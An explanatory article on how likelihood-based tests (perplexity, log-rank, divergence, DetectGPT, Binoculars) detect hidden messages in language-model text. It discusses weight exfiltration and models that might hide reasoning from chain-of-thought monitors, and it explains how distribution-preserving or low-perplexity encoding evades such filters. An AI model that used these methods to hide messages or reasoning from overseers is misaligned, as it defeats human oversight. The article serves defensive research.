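# Reference-model likelihood tests for hidden messages in generated text

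## What is being tested when one model scores another model's text?

Steganography hides a message inside something that looks ordinary so that onlookers don't suspect it exists, whereas encryption makes a message unreadable but leaves it in plain view. Text written by large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a convenient carrier because the models write fluently on almost any subject, and every paragraph involves dozens of small word choices that could each hold a little information. *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025) demonstrates an extreme case, in which one complete text is hidden inside another of equal length.

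A reference-model likelihood test checks text for hidden messages by using a second, trusted language model to compute the probability of each word. A run of improbable words suggests that something other than the normal writing process influenced the word choice. The main difficulty is that two language models never assign exactly the same probabilities to the next word, so clean text from one model can also be improbable under the other. Improbable words alone therefore don't show whether the cause is a hidden message or an ordinary difference between the models.

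### How a language model picks its words

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model takes the prompt and everything written so far, and computes a number called a logit, $z_i$, for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

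The operator sets the temperature, $T$. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top token, and a high one spreads it out. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) notes that most hiding schemes that use a language model interact with it only through the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. A likelihood test also uses the model only through these probabilities.

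The software then picks a token, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) describe a common method in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. The software lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, draws a random number in that range, and takes the token whose stretch contains the number. Many systems discard the least likely tokens before the draw. A generator produces the random numbers from a starting value, the seed, so anyone who has the model and the seed can in principle reproduce the text, although small hardware and software differences make this harder.

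A message can hide in this random draw. After the words "The results were", a model might give sizeable probabilities to "good", "mixed", "strong" and "poor". A reader who sees "mixed" cannot tell whether the model drew it at random or somebody chose it because it stands for a 1 in a private code. After "The capital of France is", there is almost no freedom to choose a different word. Entropy measures this freedom in bits. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of one bit. Rinberg and colleagues note that the best schemes can hide almost as many bits in a response as the response has entropy.

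A sender who ignored the context could in theory encode much more information, since a free choice from 200,000 tokens carries more than 17 bits per token. But the text would be gibberish, which is easy to notice without a subtle test.

### The sender, the receiver and the observer

The situation is usually described as the Prisoners' Problem, which Gustavus Simmons posed in 1984. Alice and Bob are in prison and want to plan an escape, but a warden, Eve, reads every letter and will stop the correspondence if she notices anything suspicious. Alice and Bob agree on a secret key, which Alice uses to embed a message in an innocent-looking letter and Bob uses to extract it. In the AI version, Alice may be a language model or a person who has broken into the computer that runs one.

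Eve, the observer without the key, is at a disadvantage. In *STEGOGUARD-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026), an experimental framework for testing defences against hidden messages, the receiver knows the method and its settings, and for one method also has the original model, the prompt and the encoding seed. The defender sees the prompt and the response, but doesn't have the hidden message or, more importantly for a statistical test, a clean version of the same response to compare with.

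A likelihood test involves three probability distributions that are easy to confuse. The suspect model is the one whose output the test examines. Q is its next-token distribution when it writes normally, and text drawn from Q is clean text. Q depends on the operator's settings, so the same model has a different Q at each temperature. When the choice of tokens carries a hidden message, called the payload, the output is stegotext and its distribution is S. R is the distribution of the reference model, the trusted model that scores the text.

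Suppose the text so far is "The results were", and a private code sorts the possible next words into two groups, with "good" and "strong" in one and "mixed" and "poor" in the other. The next bit of the payload determines which group the word comes from, and zeros and ones are equally common.

| Next word | Q (clean text) | S (stegotext) | R (reference model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 50% | 38% | 60% |
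| mixed | 25% | 36% | 20% |
| strong | 15% | 12% | 5% |
| poor | 10% | 14% | 15% |

Under Q the first group would supply 65% of the words. The payload cuts that to 50%, and S shifts accordingly. An observer with R and many such sentences would expect "good" 60% of the time but find it 38% of the time. Of this 22-point shortfall, twelve points are the payload shift. The other ten are the model difference, which would appear in clean text too because the suspect model uses "good" less than the reference model does. An observer who doesn't know Q has no direct way to separate the two, so the whole shortfall can look like strong evidence of tampering.

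### Ways of carrying a payload

The table shows the simplest family of methods, in which a key divides the vocabulary into parts and the payload determines which part each token must come from. Dimgba and Williams use a version that chooses only among the eight most likely eligible tokens at each position and carries one bit per token, a high rate for the field.

Synonym substitution hides a message by changing words in a finished text. The sender and receiver share a list of interchangeable words, such as "big" and "large", and which one appears in a given place encodes a bit. Most of the text stays exactly as the suspect model wrote it, so it can carry only a few bits. Dimgba and Williams's synonym messages held between one and four bits per response, and 52 of their 160 clean responses had no usable place for a substitution.

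A text's meaning can also carry a hidden message. *Conceptual Steganography* (Zhou and May, 2026) encodes information in the kinds of reasoning steps a text contains, so the exact wording matters much less.

Distribution-preserving encoding is hard for any likelihood test to detect. It scrambles the payload bits so that they look random, then uses them in place of the random numbers in the ordinary draw. For anyone without the key, S is then the same distribution as Q. Yan and colleagues list four published schemes that leave the distribution unchanged at every step.

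Invisible characters and odd spacing can also hide messages, but these methods do not depend on the model's word choices, and a simple character scan can find the known ones.

### The premise, and the first objection to it

The test assumes that hiding a payload forces the writer to make choices to which a trusted model assigns low probability. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this idea in its simplest form. A thief inside a data centre might try to smuggle out a trained model's weights, the very large file of numbers that makes up the model, through the internet connection. The post proposes treating all outgoing data as language tokens and having a small trusted model compute their perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is per token. The data centre would then block or flag high-scoring data, which should include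 weights disguised as words, since they would look like nonsense, but not normal answers.

A commenter replied that encoding data as natural-looking language is "quite easy", because normal text has entropy left over and a thief who controls the sampling can use it to encode any bits. The commenter added that low perplexity only means a model could compress the data, so the defender might as well compress all outgoing data and limit its total size. A reply in the thread said that the two measures work together, and that a thief who has to keep perplexity low can hide less in each word. Colleagues who had tried this with GPT-2 small, an early and very small language model, had seen a major trade-off between hidden data and natural perplexity, but nobody in the thread had numbers for it.

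The commenter seems right about the principle, and the reply seems right about crude senders. Rinberg and colleagues agree with both. They consider perplexity filtering an easy-to-run first defence that catches grammatical but statistically implausible text, but they expect a capable adversary to make only token changes that keep the overall perplexity low.

The premise therefore depends on three claims. First, the payload must change the distribution of the text, which distribution-preserving encoding avoids. Second, the change must favor tokens to which R gives low probability. It may not do so. In the table, the code makes "poor" more frequent, and R gives "poor" a higher probability than Q does. Third, clean text must not already score high for unrelated reasons. Each claim can hold for one combination of models and encoding scheme and fail for another.

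### Authorship, provenance and payload

Likelihood scores are also in use for other purposes, and results obtained for one purpose are easy to misread as results for another.

The best-known use of this scoring is to decide whether a machine wrote a text. *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection Under Generative Distribution* (2025) describes two influential tools for this. GLTR displays how highly a model ranked each token, so that a person can spot unusual patterns. DetectGPT makes small changes to a text and measures how its likelihood responds, on the theory that machine text sits near a local peak of likelihood. Text that looks too probable is thus evidence of machine authorship, whereas the payload premise is that improbable text is suspicious, so an eccentric human writer could fail a payload test without hiding anything.

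Testing for machine authorship is also the wrong comparison, because stegotext and clean text from the suspect model are both machine text. A perfect detector of machine writing would give the same answer for both. Dimgba and Williams state explicitly that a method able to tell human text from machine text cannot necessarily tell a model's encoded output from its unmodified output.

Testing provenance is a separate task, which means checking whether one particular model, running correctly, produced the text. Rinberg and colleagues call this inference verification. Their method requires the actual model and the seed, which a verifier uses to estimate how likely each token was if the model was sampled correctly. They report that a version of the method can distinguish a model from a copy with its numbers rounded to 4 bits within 300 tokens, with almost no errors.

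A provenance test is closer to a test for a payload than a machine-authorship test is, because a thief who tampers with the sampling produces tokens that the seed would not have produced. But a provenance test can also flag text that has no payload, since Rinberg and colleagues say that their method will flag software bugs as well as attacks. Their method also offers no protection if the model leaks its weights as part of its intended behaviour, because the computation is then correct and every token matches.

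A reference-model likelihood test requires less information than either of these. It uses the text, usually the prompt, and a model other than the one suspected of hiding a message.

### Why this matters for AI systems

Theft of weights is the most concrete worry. An AI company cannot block the server's output, because the server exists to answer users. Rinberg and colleagues consider a one-terabyte model on a system that handles about a terabyte of traffic a day. A thief who could use all of that traffic would need about a day to copy the weights. They estimate that with their verification in place, it would take more than 200 days. That delay is quite useful even if some hidden bits still get through, because a stolen model loses value as newer ones appear.

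The other worry is that models themselves might evade oversight. Many current systems write out a chain of thought, or intermediate reasoning, before they answer, and overseers read it for signs of bad intentions. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, distinguish three ways this check could fail. A model might pass on a hidden message that it already has (steganographic messaging). It might reason in a format that people can see is strange but can't read (encoded reasoning). Or it might carry out a hidden calculation inside text that appears to be about something else (steganographic reasoning). Earlier experiments produced the first two by training models against a monitor, but nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model.

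Hiding a message in an ordinary answer does seem to be hard for models. In *NEST*, Karpov (2026) asked 28 models to answer an everyday question while spelling out a number sequence in the first letters of their sentences. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, got 92% of the numbers right when the sequence had four digits and 29% when it had sixteen. In 83 attempts at hidden arithmetic and school mathematics, no model both solved the problem and encoded the working. Schulz and colleagues found an exception with a cover task that suits concealment unusually well. The visible answer tries out various ways of packing a bag, and the choice of packings can encode the hidden calculation. GPT-5.5 reached 92% on the hidden task this way, against 46% when it had to answer without written reasoning. None of the eight other models succeeded.

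When a thief tampers with a server, a likelihood test has a clear baseline Q, which is what the same model would have written without the thief. When the model itself is the sender, there may be no such baseline. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that the search for one is circular, because an investigator must already be able to recognise harmful reasoning to collect samples of harmless reasoning. Borrowing a baseline from another model doesn't obviously help, because normal reasoning varies a great deal between models and training methods. They reproduce a passage of reasoning from OpenAI's o3 model that is full of strangely chosen words, and they cannot say whether it is a code or a harmless leftover of training. A reference model would very likely give that passage a high score, but the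 investigator still wouldn't know which it was.

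## How are perplexity, log-rank and divergence scores computed?

Perplexity, log-rank and similar scores all start from the probability the reference model assigns to each token in the text. Obtaining these probabilities takes little compute because the model only has to process the existing text.

### From a text to a list of probabilities

The observer first splits the text into tokens with the reference model's tokenizer, the program that maps characters to entries in the model's vocabulary. The observer then runs the whole sequence through the model once, in a "forward pass". At every position, this gives a probability distribution over the vocabulary, computed only from the tokens before it. The observer records the probability and rank of the token that actually appears at each position. A token's rank is its place when all the candidates are sorted from most to least probable.

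The first token has no earlier tokens from which to predict it. Yan and colleagues leave it out of their perplexity formula, while *Generative Text Steganography with Large Language Model* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) includes it. The choice makes little difference to the perplexity of a long text, but it can matter for a ten-word sentence.

In *DetectLLM*, a study of how to detect machine-written text, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) estimated that the pass takes 0.04 to 0.6 seconds per text for models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters.

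### Surprisal and perplexity

The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of its probability. If $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, then

$$s_t = -\log_2 R(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

A token with probability one half has a surprisal of one bit, and a token with probability one in a thousand has about ten. The mean over all $n$ tokens is the basic score, and perplexity is the same score with the logarithm undone:

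$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} s_t \qquad\qquad \text{PPL} = 2^{\bar{s}}$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the text was as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

Suppose a toy reference model has three tokens, A, B and C, and gives them probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 at every position. The observer scores the text A B A C. The surprisals are 0.32, 2.74, 0.32 and 4.32 bits, so the mean is 1.93 bits and the perplexity is 3.80.

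If R had written the text, the expected surprisal would be R's entropy, which is 0.80 × 0.32 + 0.15 × 2.74 + 0.05 × 4.32 = 0.88 bits per token. The text's score of 1.93 is about one bit per token higher. In a real model the entropy changes from position to position, so the observer can subtract it at each one. A text then doesn't score high just because its subject leaves many choices open.

Mean surprisal rises if the text drifts generally towards unlikely words or if it contains a few extremely unlikely ones, so a high score doesn't distinguish the two. An observer who only looks for high scores will also miss text that is too predictable. Forty A's in a row would have a mean surprisal of 0.32 bits and pass easily, although R would write that sequence only about once in 7,500 attempts.

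Researchers used perplexity to look for hidden messages well before large language models existed. In *Linguistic steganography detection based on perplexity*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2008) tested it on the output of NICETEXT, an early program that disguises data as sentences. Their method distinguished this output from normal text with over 99% accuracy for passages longer than 400 bytes (roughly 70 English words) and over 85% for single sentences. Because the comparison was with normal text, the method may have detected clumsy computer-generated prose rather than hidden messages.

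With fluent generators, it is harder to predict whether stegotext will score above or below ordinary text. Wu and colleagues used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to score stegotext from several schemes. Ordinary news sentences had an average perplexity of 186. Text from Discop, a distribution-preserving scheme, averaged 47, and text from ADG, which nearly preserves the distribution, averaged 710. The encoding can't explain much of the gap between Discop and ADG, since neither scheme changes its generator's probabilities by much. Length and capitalization probably matter more. The Discop texts were over four times as long, and the printed ADG sample is all in lower case, which would raise GPT-2's perplexity on any news text.

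Perplexity also makes differences look larger than they are. A perplexity of 710 is about fifteen times a perplexity of 47, but the difference is 3.9 bits per token. Averaging perplexities also gives a different result from computing perplexity from mean surprisal, because a few bizarre sentences can dominate the average. Mean surprisal is easier to work with for both reasons.

### Ranks and the log-rank ratio

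*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) popularised the use of ranks. Its tool measures the probability and rank of each word, and the entropy of the model's prediction. It colours a word green if it was among the model's top 10 predictions, yellow for the top 100, red for the top 1,000 and purple for anything lower. Machine text comes out mostly green and yellow. Words in human text fell outside GPT-2's top 100 predictions, and so were coloured red or purple, 2.41 times as often as words in machine text.

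In their tests, a classifier that used the four colour groups reached an AUROC of 0.87, against 0.71 for one that used average probability. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random text of one kind above a random text of the other, so guessing gives 0.5. The average-probability score varied widely between test sets, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

Averaging the raw ranks works badly, because one token at rank 30,000 would swamp a whole page of ordinary ones. The usual remedy is to take logarithms:

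$$\text{mean log-rank} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln r_t$$

In A B A C the ranks are 1, 2, 1 and 3. Their natural logarithms are 0, 0.69, 0 and 1.10, which gives a mean of 0.45. Su and colleagues found that log-rank separated human from machine text much better than raw rank did, with an AUROC of 0.84 compared with 0.72 on news articles, averaged over seven models. Some papers, such as *To Burst or Not to Burst* (2024), add up the log-ranks instead of averaging them. A sum grows with the length of the text, so it only makes sense for texts of equal length.

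Log-rank and surprisal can differ sharply. If R gives two candidates 51% and 49%, the second has a surprisal of 1.03 bits, hardly more than the first. If R gives them 98% and 1%, the second has a surprisal of 6.6 bits. The second candidate's log-rank is 0.69 in both cases. Log-rank therefore doesn't reflect how implausible a second choice was, but it can shift when surprisal barely does. For example, if a suspect model normally always picks the top token and a code makes it alternate between two nearly equal candidates, mean surprisal would hardly move, while mean log-rank would rise from 0 to 0.35. If the model normally picked at random between the two, clean text would already have a mean log-rank of about 0.35, so log-rank would not reveal the code.

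Su and colleagues combined the two measures in a score called LRR, the log-likelihood log-rank ratio. It divides mean surprisal by mean log-rank:

$$\text{LRR} = \frac{-\sum_t \ln R(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\sum_t \ln r_t}$$

For A B A C, LRR is the surprisal divided by the log-rank, 1.33 ÷ 0.45, or about 3.0. Both use natural logs. Machine text generally has a higher ratio than human text. LRR reached an AUROC of 0.89 on Wikipedia paragraphs, compared with 0.81 for log-rank alone, but it led by only one or two points on news and stories. The ratio is undefined when every token is the top choice, which can easily happen in a short, predictable answer.

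They also proposed NPR, which compares the log-rank of a text with that of many slightly rewritten copies. NPR is closely related to DetectGPT, and with fifty copies it needs at least fifty times as much computation as a simple score. All of these experiments tested how well the scores distinguish human from machine text, and in those by Su and colleagues the model that wrote the text also scored it. The AUROC figures are therefore a guide to how the scores behave, but only weak evidence of how well they would detect a payload.

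### Rare tokens and uneven texts

An average can hide a few very improbable tokens. One remedy is to calculate the share of tokens whose probability falls below a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.10, that share is one in four for A B A C, compared with one in twenty for R's own text. This score is good at catching crude substitutions, where an encoder occasionally inserts a word that doesn't fit. It ignores everything above the cutoff, so it misses a code that uses only plausible words.

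Another remedy is to measure how surprisal varies within the text. Suppose two texts of ten equally long sentences both have a mean of 3.0 bits per token. In the first, every sentence scores 3.0. In the second, nine sentences score 2.8 and one scores 4.8. The higher variance of the second text's sentence scores shows that it contains a passage worth inspecting. A payload confined to one paragraph could raise the variance, but so could a quotation, a list of names or a line of computer code. A payload spread evenly through the text would raise every sentence's score by the same amount and leave the variance unchanged.

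*To Burst or Not to Burst* applies the same idea to individual tokens' ranks and probabilities. It divides the standard deviation by the mean, which makes texts with different averages easier to compare. For the surprisals in A B A C, this ratio is 0.88.

| Score | A B A C | Expected if R wrote the text | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean surprisal | 1.93 bits | 0.88 bits | A general drift towards unlikely tokens | Changes that cancel out |
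| Perplexity | 3.80 | 1.85 | The same as mean surprisal | The same as mean surprisal |
| Mean log-rank | 0.45 | 0.16 | Frequent second and third choices | How unlikely those choices were |
| Share below 0.10 | 25% | 5% | A few badly fitting tokens | Codes that use only plausible tokens |
| Variance across sentences | needs several sentences | depends on the text | A payload in one passage | A payload spread evenly |

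The perplexity of 1.85 in the third column is the perplexity at R's expected surprisal.

### Divergence needs more than the text

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, so it is the natural way to describe how a payload changes a model's output. But an observer who has only the text and the reference model can't calculate it.

What the observer can do is estimate the cross-entropy. This is the average surprisal that R would assign to an endless supply of text from the same source, and the mean surprisal of the text at hand is a sample estimate of it. Cross-entropy has two parts. For stegotext with distribution S,

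$$H(S,R) = H(S) + D_{\text{KL}}(S \,\|\, R)$$

The first part is the source's own randomness and the second is its divergence from R. Scoring the text gives only their sum. For example, one writer using the toy vocabulary picks tokens at random, A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. This writer has an entropy of 1.5 bits and diverges from R by 0.43 bits. Another writer repeats A B A C forever, with an entropy of zero and a divergence of 1.93 bits. Both have a long-run mean surprisal of 1.93 bits, so the score doesn't distinguish them, although a person would spot the repetition at once.

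Papers on steganography report a different divergence, between the suspect model's distribution before and after encoding. Yan and colleagues call it step-level KL divergence:

$$D_{\text{step}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} D_{\text{KL}}(Q_t \,\|\, S_t)$$

Here $Q_t$ and $S_t$ are the complete distributions at position $t$. Calculating the divergence requires the suspect model's probabilities for every candidate token and the details of the encoding. A researcher who designs a scheme has this information, but an outside observer has none of it. The formula doesn't use the reference model.

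Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Secure Generative Linguistic Steganography*, worked out this quantity for codes that divide the vocabulary into groups. If there are $u$ groups, all equally likely to be chosen by the payload, and $\eta_i$ is the total probability that Q gives to group $i$, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, S) = \sum_{i=1}^{u} \eta_i \log_2 (u\,\eta_i)$$

In the "The results were" example, the two groups had 65% and 35% of the probability, so the formula gives 0.65 × log₂ 1.3 + 0.35 × log₂ 0.7, or about 0.07 bits per token. The divergence is zero when all the groups have equal probability. ADG, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in the same paper, therefore makes the groups as equal as it can at every step. Real probabilities rarely divide evenly, so about 0.03 to 0.05 bits of divergence remained in their experiments.

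KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, and some papers use the reverse order. For the code above, the two orders give similar values (0.066 and 0.068 bits). But if a scheme uses only the eight most likely tokens, every other token has zero probability under S, so the divergence of S from Q is finite while the divergence of Q from S is infinite.

The same papers often report a different, text-level measure, also labelled KL divergence, that compares two collections of texts. To calculate it, Zhang and colleagues converted each of 1,000 stegotexts and 1,000 human-written texts into a list of 100 numbers, called an embedding, that roughly represents its content. They then assumed that the embeddings in each collection follow a bell curve in every dimension, and calculated the divergence between the curves from their means and standard deviations. This method needs no token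 probabilities, but it needs a large collection of texts already known to contain messages, so it can't score a single suspicious text.

Step-level and text-level divergence can rank schemes in opposite orders. On film reviews, ADG had a step-level divergence of 0.033 bits and a text-level divergence of 1.946. A cautious version of a rival scheme, Patient-Huffman, had 0.327 and 0.767. ADG changed the model's probabilities about a tenth as much, but its texts were further from the human ones. This is probably because the text-level figure includes the difference between the model's text and human text, which would exist without any payload. Text-level figures from different papers are not comparable, because they depend on the embedding. Wu and colleagues, for example, used a similar formula with embeddings from another model.

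### What else moves the numbers

An observer rarely knows everything about how the text came about, and several ordinary details can change the scores of clean text.

The observer should put the prompt in front of the text and average the scores only over the answer. Without the prompt, the reference model can infer the topic, language and style only from the answer itself, and the opening words become much more surprising. If the prompt asked for text without the letter "e", for example, the answer would contain many word choices that seem odd to anyone who hasn't seen the request. Gehrmann and colleagues noted in 2019 that hidden starting text changes the distribution even for an observer with access to the generating model. In a preliminary look, they found that the effect faded fairly quickly, but they used GPT-2, which mostly continued the text in front of it. The effect may well last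 much longer in a chatbot that follows detailed instructions for pages.

Sampling temperature changes the surprisal of clean text, even when the suspect model has the same probabilities as the toy reference model R. The mean surprisal under R is 0.42 bits per token at a temperature of 0.5, 0.88 at 1 and 1.28 at 1.5. If the operator samples at 1.5 and an observer wrongly assumes 1, the observer would see an excess of 0.4 bits per token in text with no payload. Experiments by Su and colleagues fit this pattern. Average log-probability separated human from machine text with an AUROC of 0.99 when the machine text was sampled at a temperature of 0.5, but only 0.81 at 1. If the observer knows the temperature, the obvious correction is to apply it to the reference model before scoring.

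**Top-p truncation.** Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$ and discards the rest. With $p$ = 0.95, the toy model would never generate C, and the mean surprisal of its text would fall from 0.88 to 0.70 bits. In Su and colleagues' experiments with four models on news articles, truncation at $p$ = 0.96 raised the AUROC of average log-probability from about 0.79 to 0.87, presumably because it made the machine text more predictable.

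If truncation prevents a model from ever writing C and a C appears anyway, something interfered with the sampling. The observer can only check for this with the suspect model's own probabilities and exact truncation setting, because another model would cut the list off in a different place. The observer should also avoid truncating R when calculating surprisal, because discarded tokens have a probability of zero and a single one in the text would make the score infinite.

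Four tokens are far too few to judge a text. About 9% of four-token texts sampled from R would be at least as surprising as A B A C. The surprisal of one token from R has a standard deviation of 1.17 bits, so the mean over $n$ independent tokens has a standard error of $1.17/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.58 bits for four tokens and 0.06 for 400. Tokens in real text depend on each other, so the true error is usually larger. The smaller error on longer texts is probably much of the reason Meng and colleagues did better on passages than on single sentences. The first few tokens of a text also tend to be surprising because they have little context, and this affects the mean more in short texts. It is best to compare a text only with clean texts of similar length.

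Models with different tokenizers can split the same text into different numbers of tokens, which changes their per-token scores. Suppose two reference models both assign a sentence a total surprisal of 60 bits, but one splits it into 20 tokens and the other into 25. The first model's score is 3.0 bits per token, a perplexity of 8, and the second's is 2.4 bits per token, a perplexity of 5.3. Dividing total surprisal by the number of characters or bytes instead makes the scores comparable. Ranks have no such fix, because a rank among one model's tokens has no exact counterpart in another vocabulary. Step-level divergence between Q and R has the same problem, since it compares the two models token by token.

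A tokenizer can even remove part of the evidence. The same word can often be split in more than one way. For example, "understand" may be a single token or "under" followed by "stand". Yan and colleagues discuss the problem this creates for the receiver, who may split the text differently from the sender and extract the wrong message. It also affects an observer who sees only the finished text, because the reference tokenizer will split the word in its usual way and an unusual split by the suspect model will not affect the score. An observer inside the data centre who can record the original tokens would still see the unusual split, provided the reference model uses the same vocabulary.

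## How do DetectGPT and Binoculars work, and what changes when the target is a hidden message?

A raw surprisal score is hard to interpret because some kinds of text, such as poems, leave the writer far more choice than others, such as tax forms. DetectGPT, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars therefore compare a text's surprisal with an estimate of what to expect from that particular text. All three are designed to tell machine writing from human writing, and they treat improbable text as human. Someone looking for a hidden message can't adopt their verdicts unchanged, but the comparison is still useful.

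### DetectGPT compares a text with rewritten copies

*DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee et al., 2023) found that text from a language model tends to sit near a local peak of that model's probability, so most small rewrites of it are less probable than the original. Human writers don't follow the model's probabilities, so rewriting a human sentence lowers its probability less and can raise it.

Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, break the method into three steps:

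1. Perturb. A separate model, such as T5, blanks out parts of the text and fills them in again, which produces many slightly different copies.
2. Score. The suspected source model computes the log-probability of the original and of every copy.
3. Compare. The detector subtracts the copies' average log-probability from the original's, and calls the text machine-written if the difference is large enough.

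With $k$ copies $\tilde{x}_1, \dots, \tilde{x}_k$ and a scoring model $p$, the score is

$$d(x) = \log p(x) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p(\tilde{x}_i)$$

The toy model R gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. Under R, the text A A A A has a total surprisal of 1.29 bits. Changing any one A to a B raises that to 3.70 bits, so A A A A is at a peak where every such rewrite is less probable, and its score is +2.4. The text A B A C has a total surprisal of 7.70 bits. Changing either A to a B raises it to 10.12, but changing the B to an A lowers it to 5.29, and changing the C to an A lowers it to 3.70. These four rewrites average 7.31 bits, so the score is −0.4. A B A C is not at a peak, and DetectGPT would lean towards calling it human.

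In this example, only the rewrites that removed an unlikely token raised the probability. An observer who suspects a synonym code could look for words whose replacement raises the probability, since an ordinary rewrite would often restore the more natural word. But DetectGPT averages over rewrites of the whole text, so a few substituted words in a long one would barely affect the score.

DetectGPT is slow, like the closely related NPR, and depends on the quality of the rewriting. If the rewriting model fills the blanks clumsily, nearly every copy will be less probable than the original, and even human text will seem to be at a local peak in probability.

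### Fast-DetectGPT replaces the copies with a calculation

Bao and colleagues removed the rewriting step. At each position in the original text, their method considers which other tokens could have followed the same preceding words. A sampling model gives the probabilities of these alternatives, P, and a scoring model gives their log-probabilities. In what follows, R is the scoring model. Because every position keeps its original context, one pass through each model is enough to calculate the average log-probability over all alternatives exactly. They reported a 340-fold speed-up over DetectGPT.

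For each position $t$, the calculation needs three quantities:

$$\ell_t = \log R(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \qquad \mu_t = \sum_v P_t(v)\log R_t(v) \qquad \nu_t = \sum_v P_t(v)\,(\log R_t(v))^2 - \mu_t^2$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the log-probability of the token that appeared, $\mu_t$ is the log-probability to expect if P had chosen the token, and $\nu_t$ is the variance around that expectation. The score adds up the differences and divides by the standard deviation of the total:

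$$d_{\text{fast}} = \frac{\sum_t (\ell_t - \mu_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \nu_t}}$$

Suppose R is both the sampling and the scoring model. The log-probability of A B A C is −(0.32 + 2.74 + 0.32 + 4.32) = −7.70 bits. R's own text would average −0.884 bits per token, or −3.54 bits for four tokens. The standard deviation is 1.17 bits for one token and 1.17 × √4 = 2.33 bits for four. The score is therefore

$$d_{\text{fast}} = \frac{-7.70 - (-3.54)}{2.33} \approx -1.8$$

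So the log-probability of A B A C under R is 1.8 standard deviations below the average for text sampled from R. The base of the logarithm doesn't matter, because it cancels.

A bell curve doesn't reliably convert this score into a probability for short texts. It puts about 4% of cases below −1.8, but the true figure for four-token texts from R is 9%. The bell curve is more accurate for longer texts, but the score's magnitude also grows with length. A text of 400 tokens with the same proportions of A, B and C would score −17.9, although it is no more unusual per token. A threshold therefore only makes sense for texts of roughly the length it was designed for.

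Operators of proprietary models may reveal only part of the probability distribution. In an example from *Glimpse* (2024), a model gives "Joe" 37%, "Biden" 24% and "Donald" 11% after the word "President". The remaining 28% belongs to tokens that the user may not be able to see. Fast-DetectGPT needs those probabilities to calculate an average, so *Glimpse* estimates them. An observer who uses a commercial model as the reference would face the same problem.

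### Binoculars and the missing prompt

In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) introduced Binoculars, which also compares a text with expectations, for cases where the detector doesn't know the prompt. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer is quite predictable given the request, but a model that is given only the answer assigns a very low probability to "capybara" and "astrophysicist" appearing together. Falcon, an openly available language model, gave the answer a log-perplexity (mean surprisal) of 2.20, well above the average for both human and machine text. A simple perplexity test would have classified it as human, as DetectGPT did.

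The remedy is to divide log-perplexity by what Hans and colleagues call cross-perplexity. This is the average surprisal that one model would assign to the next-token predictions of another while both read the same text. As they ran it, the calculation is

$$B = \frac{-\sum_t \log R(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{-\sum_t \sum_v P_t(v) \log R_t(v)}$$

An unusual subject makes the next word harder for any model to predict, so it tends to raise the denominator along with the numerator. The capybara answer had a ratio of 0.73, below the threshold of 0.901, and Binoculars correctly classified it as machine-generated. The denominator only partly corrects for the unusual subject, because the first appearance of "capybara" raises the numerator sharply, while the denominator reflects only how uncertain the models' predictions were before the word appeared.

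If R fills both roles in the toy example, the ratio for A B A C is 1.93 ÷ 0.88, or 2.18. Text generated by R would average about 1. P could instead be a slightly different model that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The text and the scoring model are unchanged, but the expected surprisal rises to 1.20 bits, so the ratio falls to 1.60 and the Fast-DetectGPT score moves from −1.8 to −1.0.

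Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars both compare a text's actual log-probability with its expected log-probability. Fast-DetectGPT subtracts the expected value from the actual one and scales the result, whereas Binoculars divides one by the other. Given the same pair of models, they will usually agree about which texts look odd, so their agreement shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

In a payload test, the observer often has the prompt. This mostly removes the capybara problem, in which generated text looks surprising because the prompt that led to it is missing. Dividing by the expected surprisal still helps when the subject allows many plausible next words, but Binoculars loses much of its advantage over plain surprisal.

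### Which of the two models scores the text

Hans and colleagues call their two models the observer and the performer, but their paper is inconsistent about which does what. In the introduction, the observer scores the text. In the general formula, one model both scores the text and weights the alternatives in the denominator. In the experiments, Falcon-7B-Instruct, a version of Falcon-7B further trained to follow instructions, scored the text, and the original Falcon-7B supplied the weights.

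In *CrisisFake*, a test of detectors on social-media posts about disasters, Zhou and Zhan (2026) spell out their calculation, which matches Hans and colleagues' experiments rather than their general formula. The performer (R in the notation used here) is the instruction-tuned model, and it scores the text. The observer (P) is the original model, and it provides the probabilities of the alternatives.

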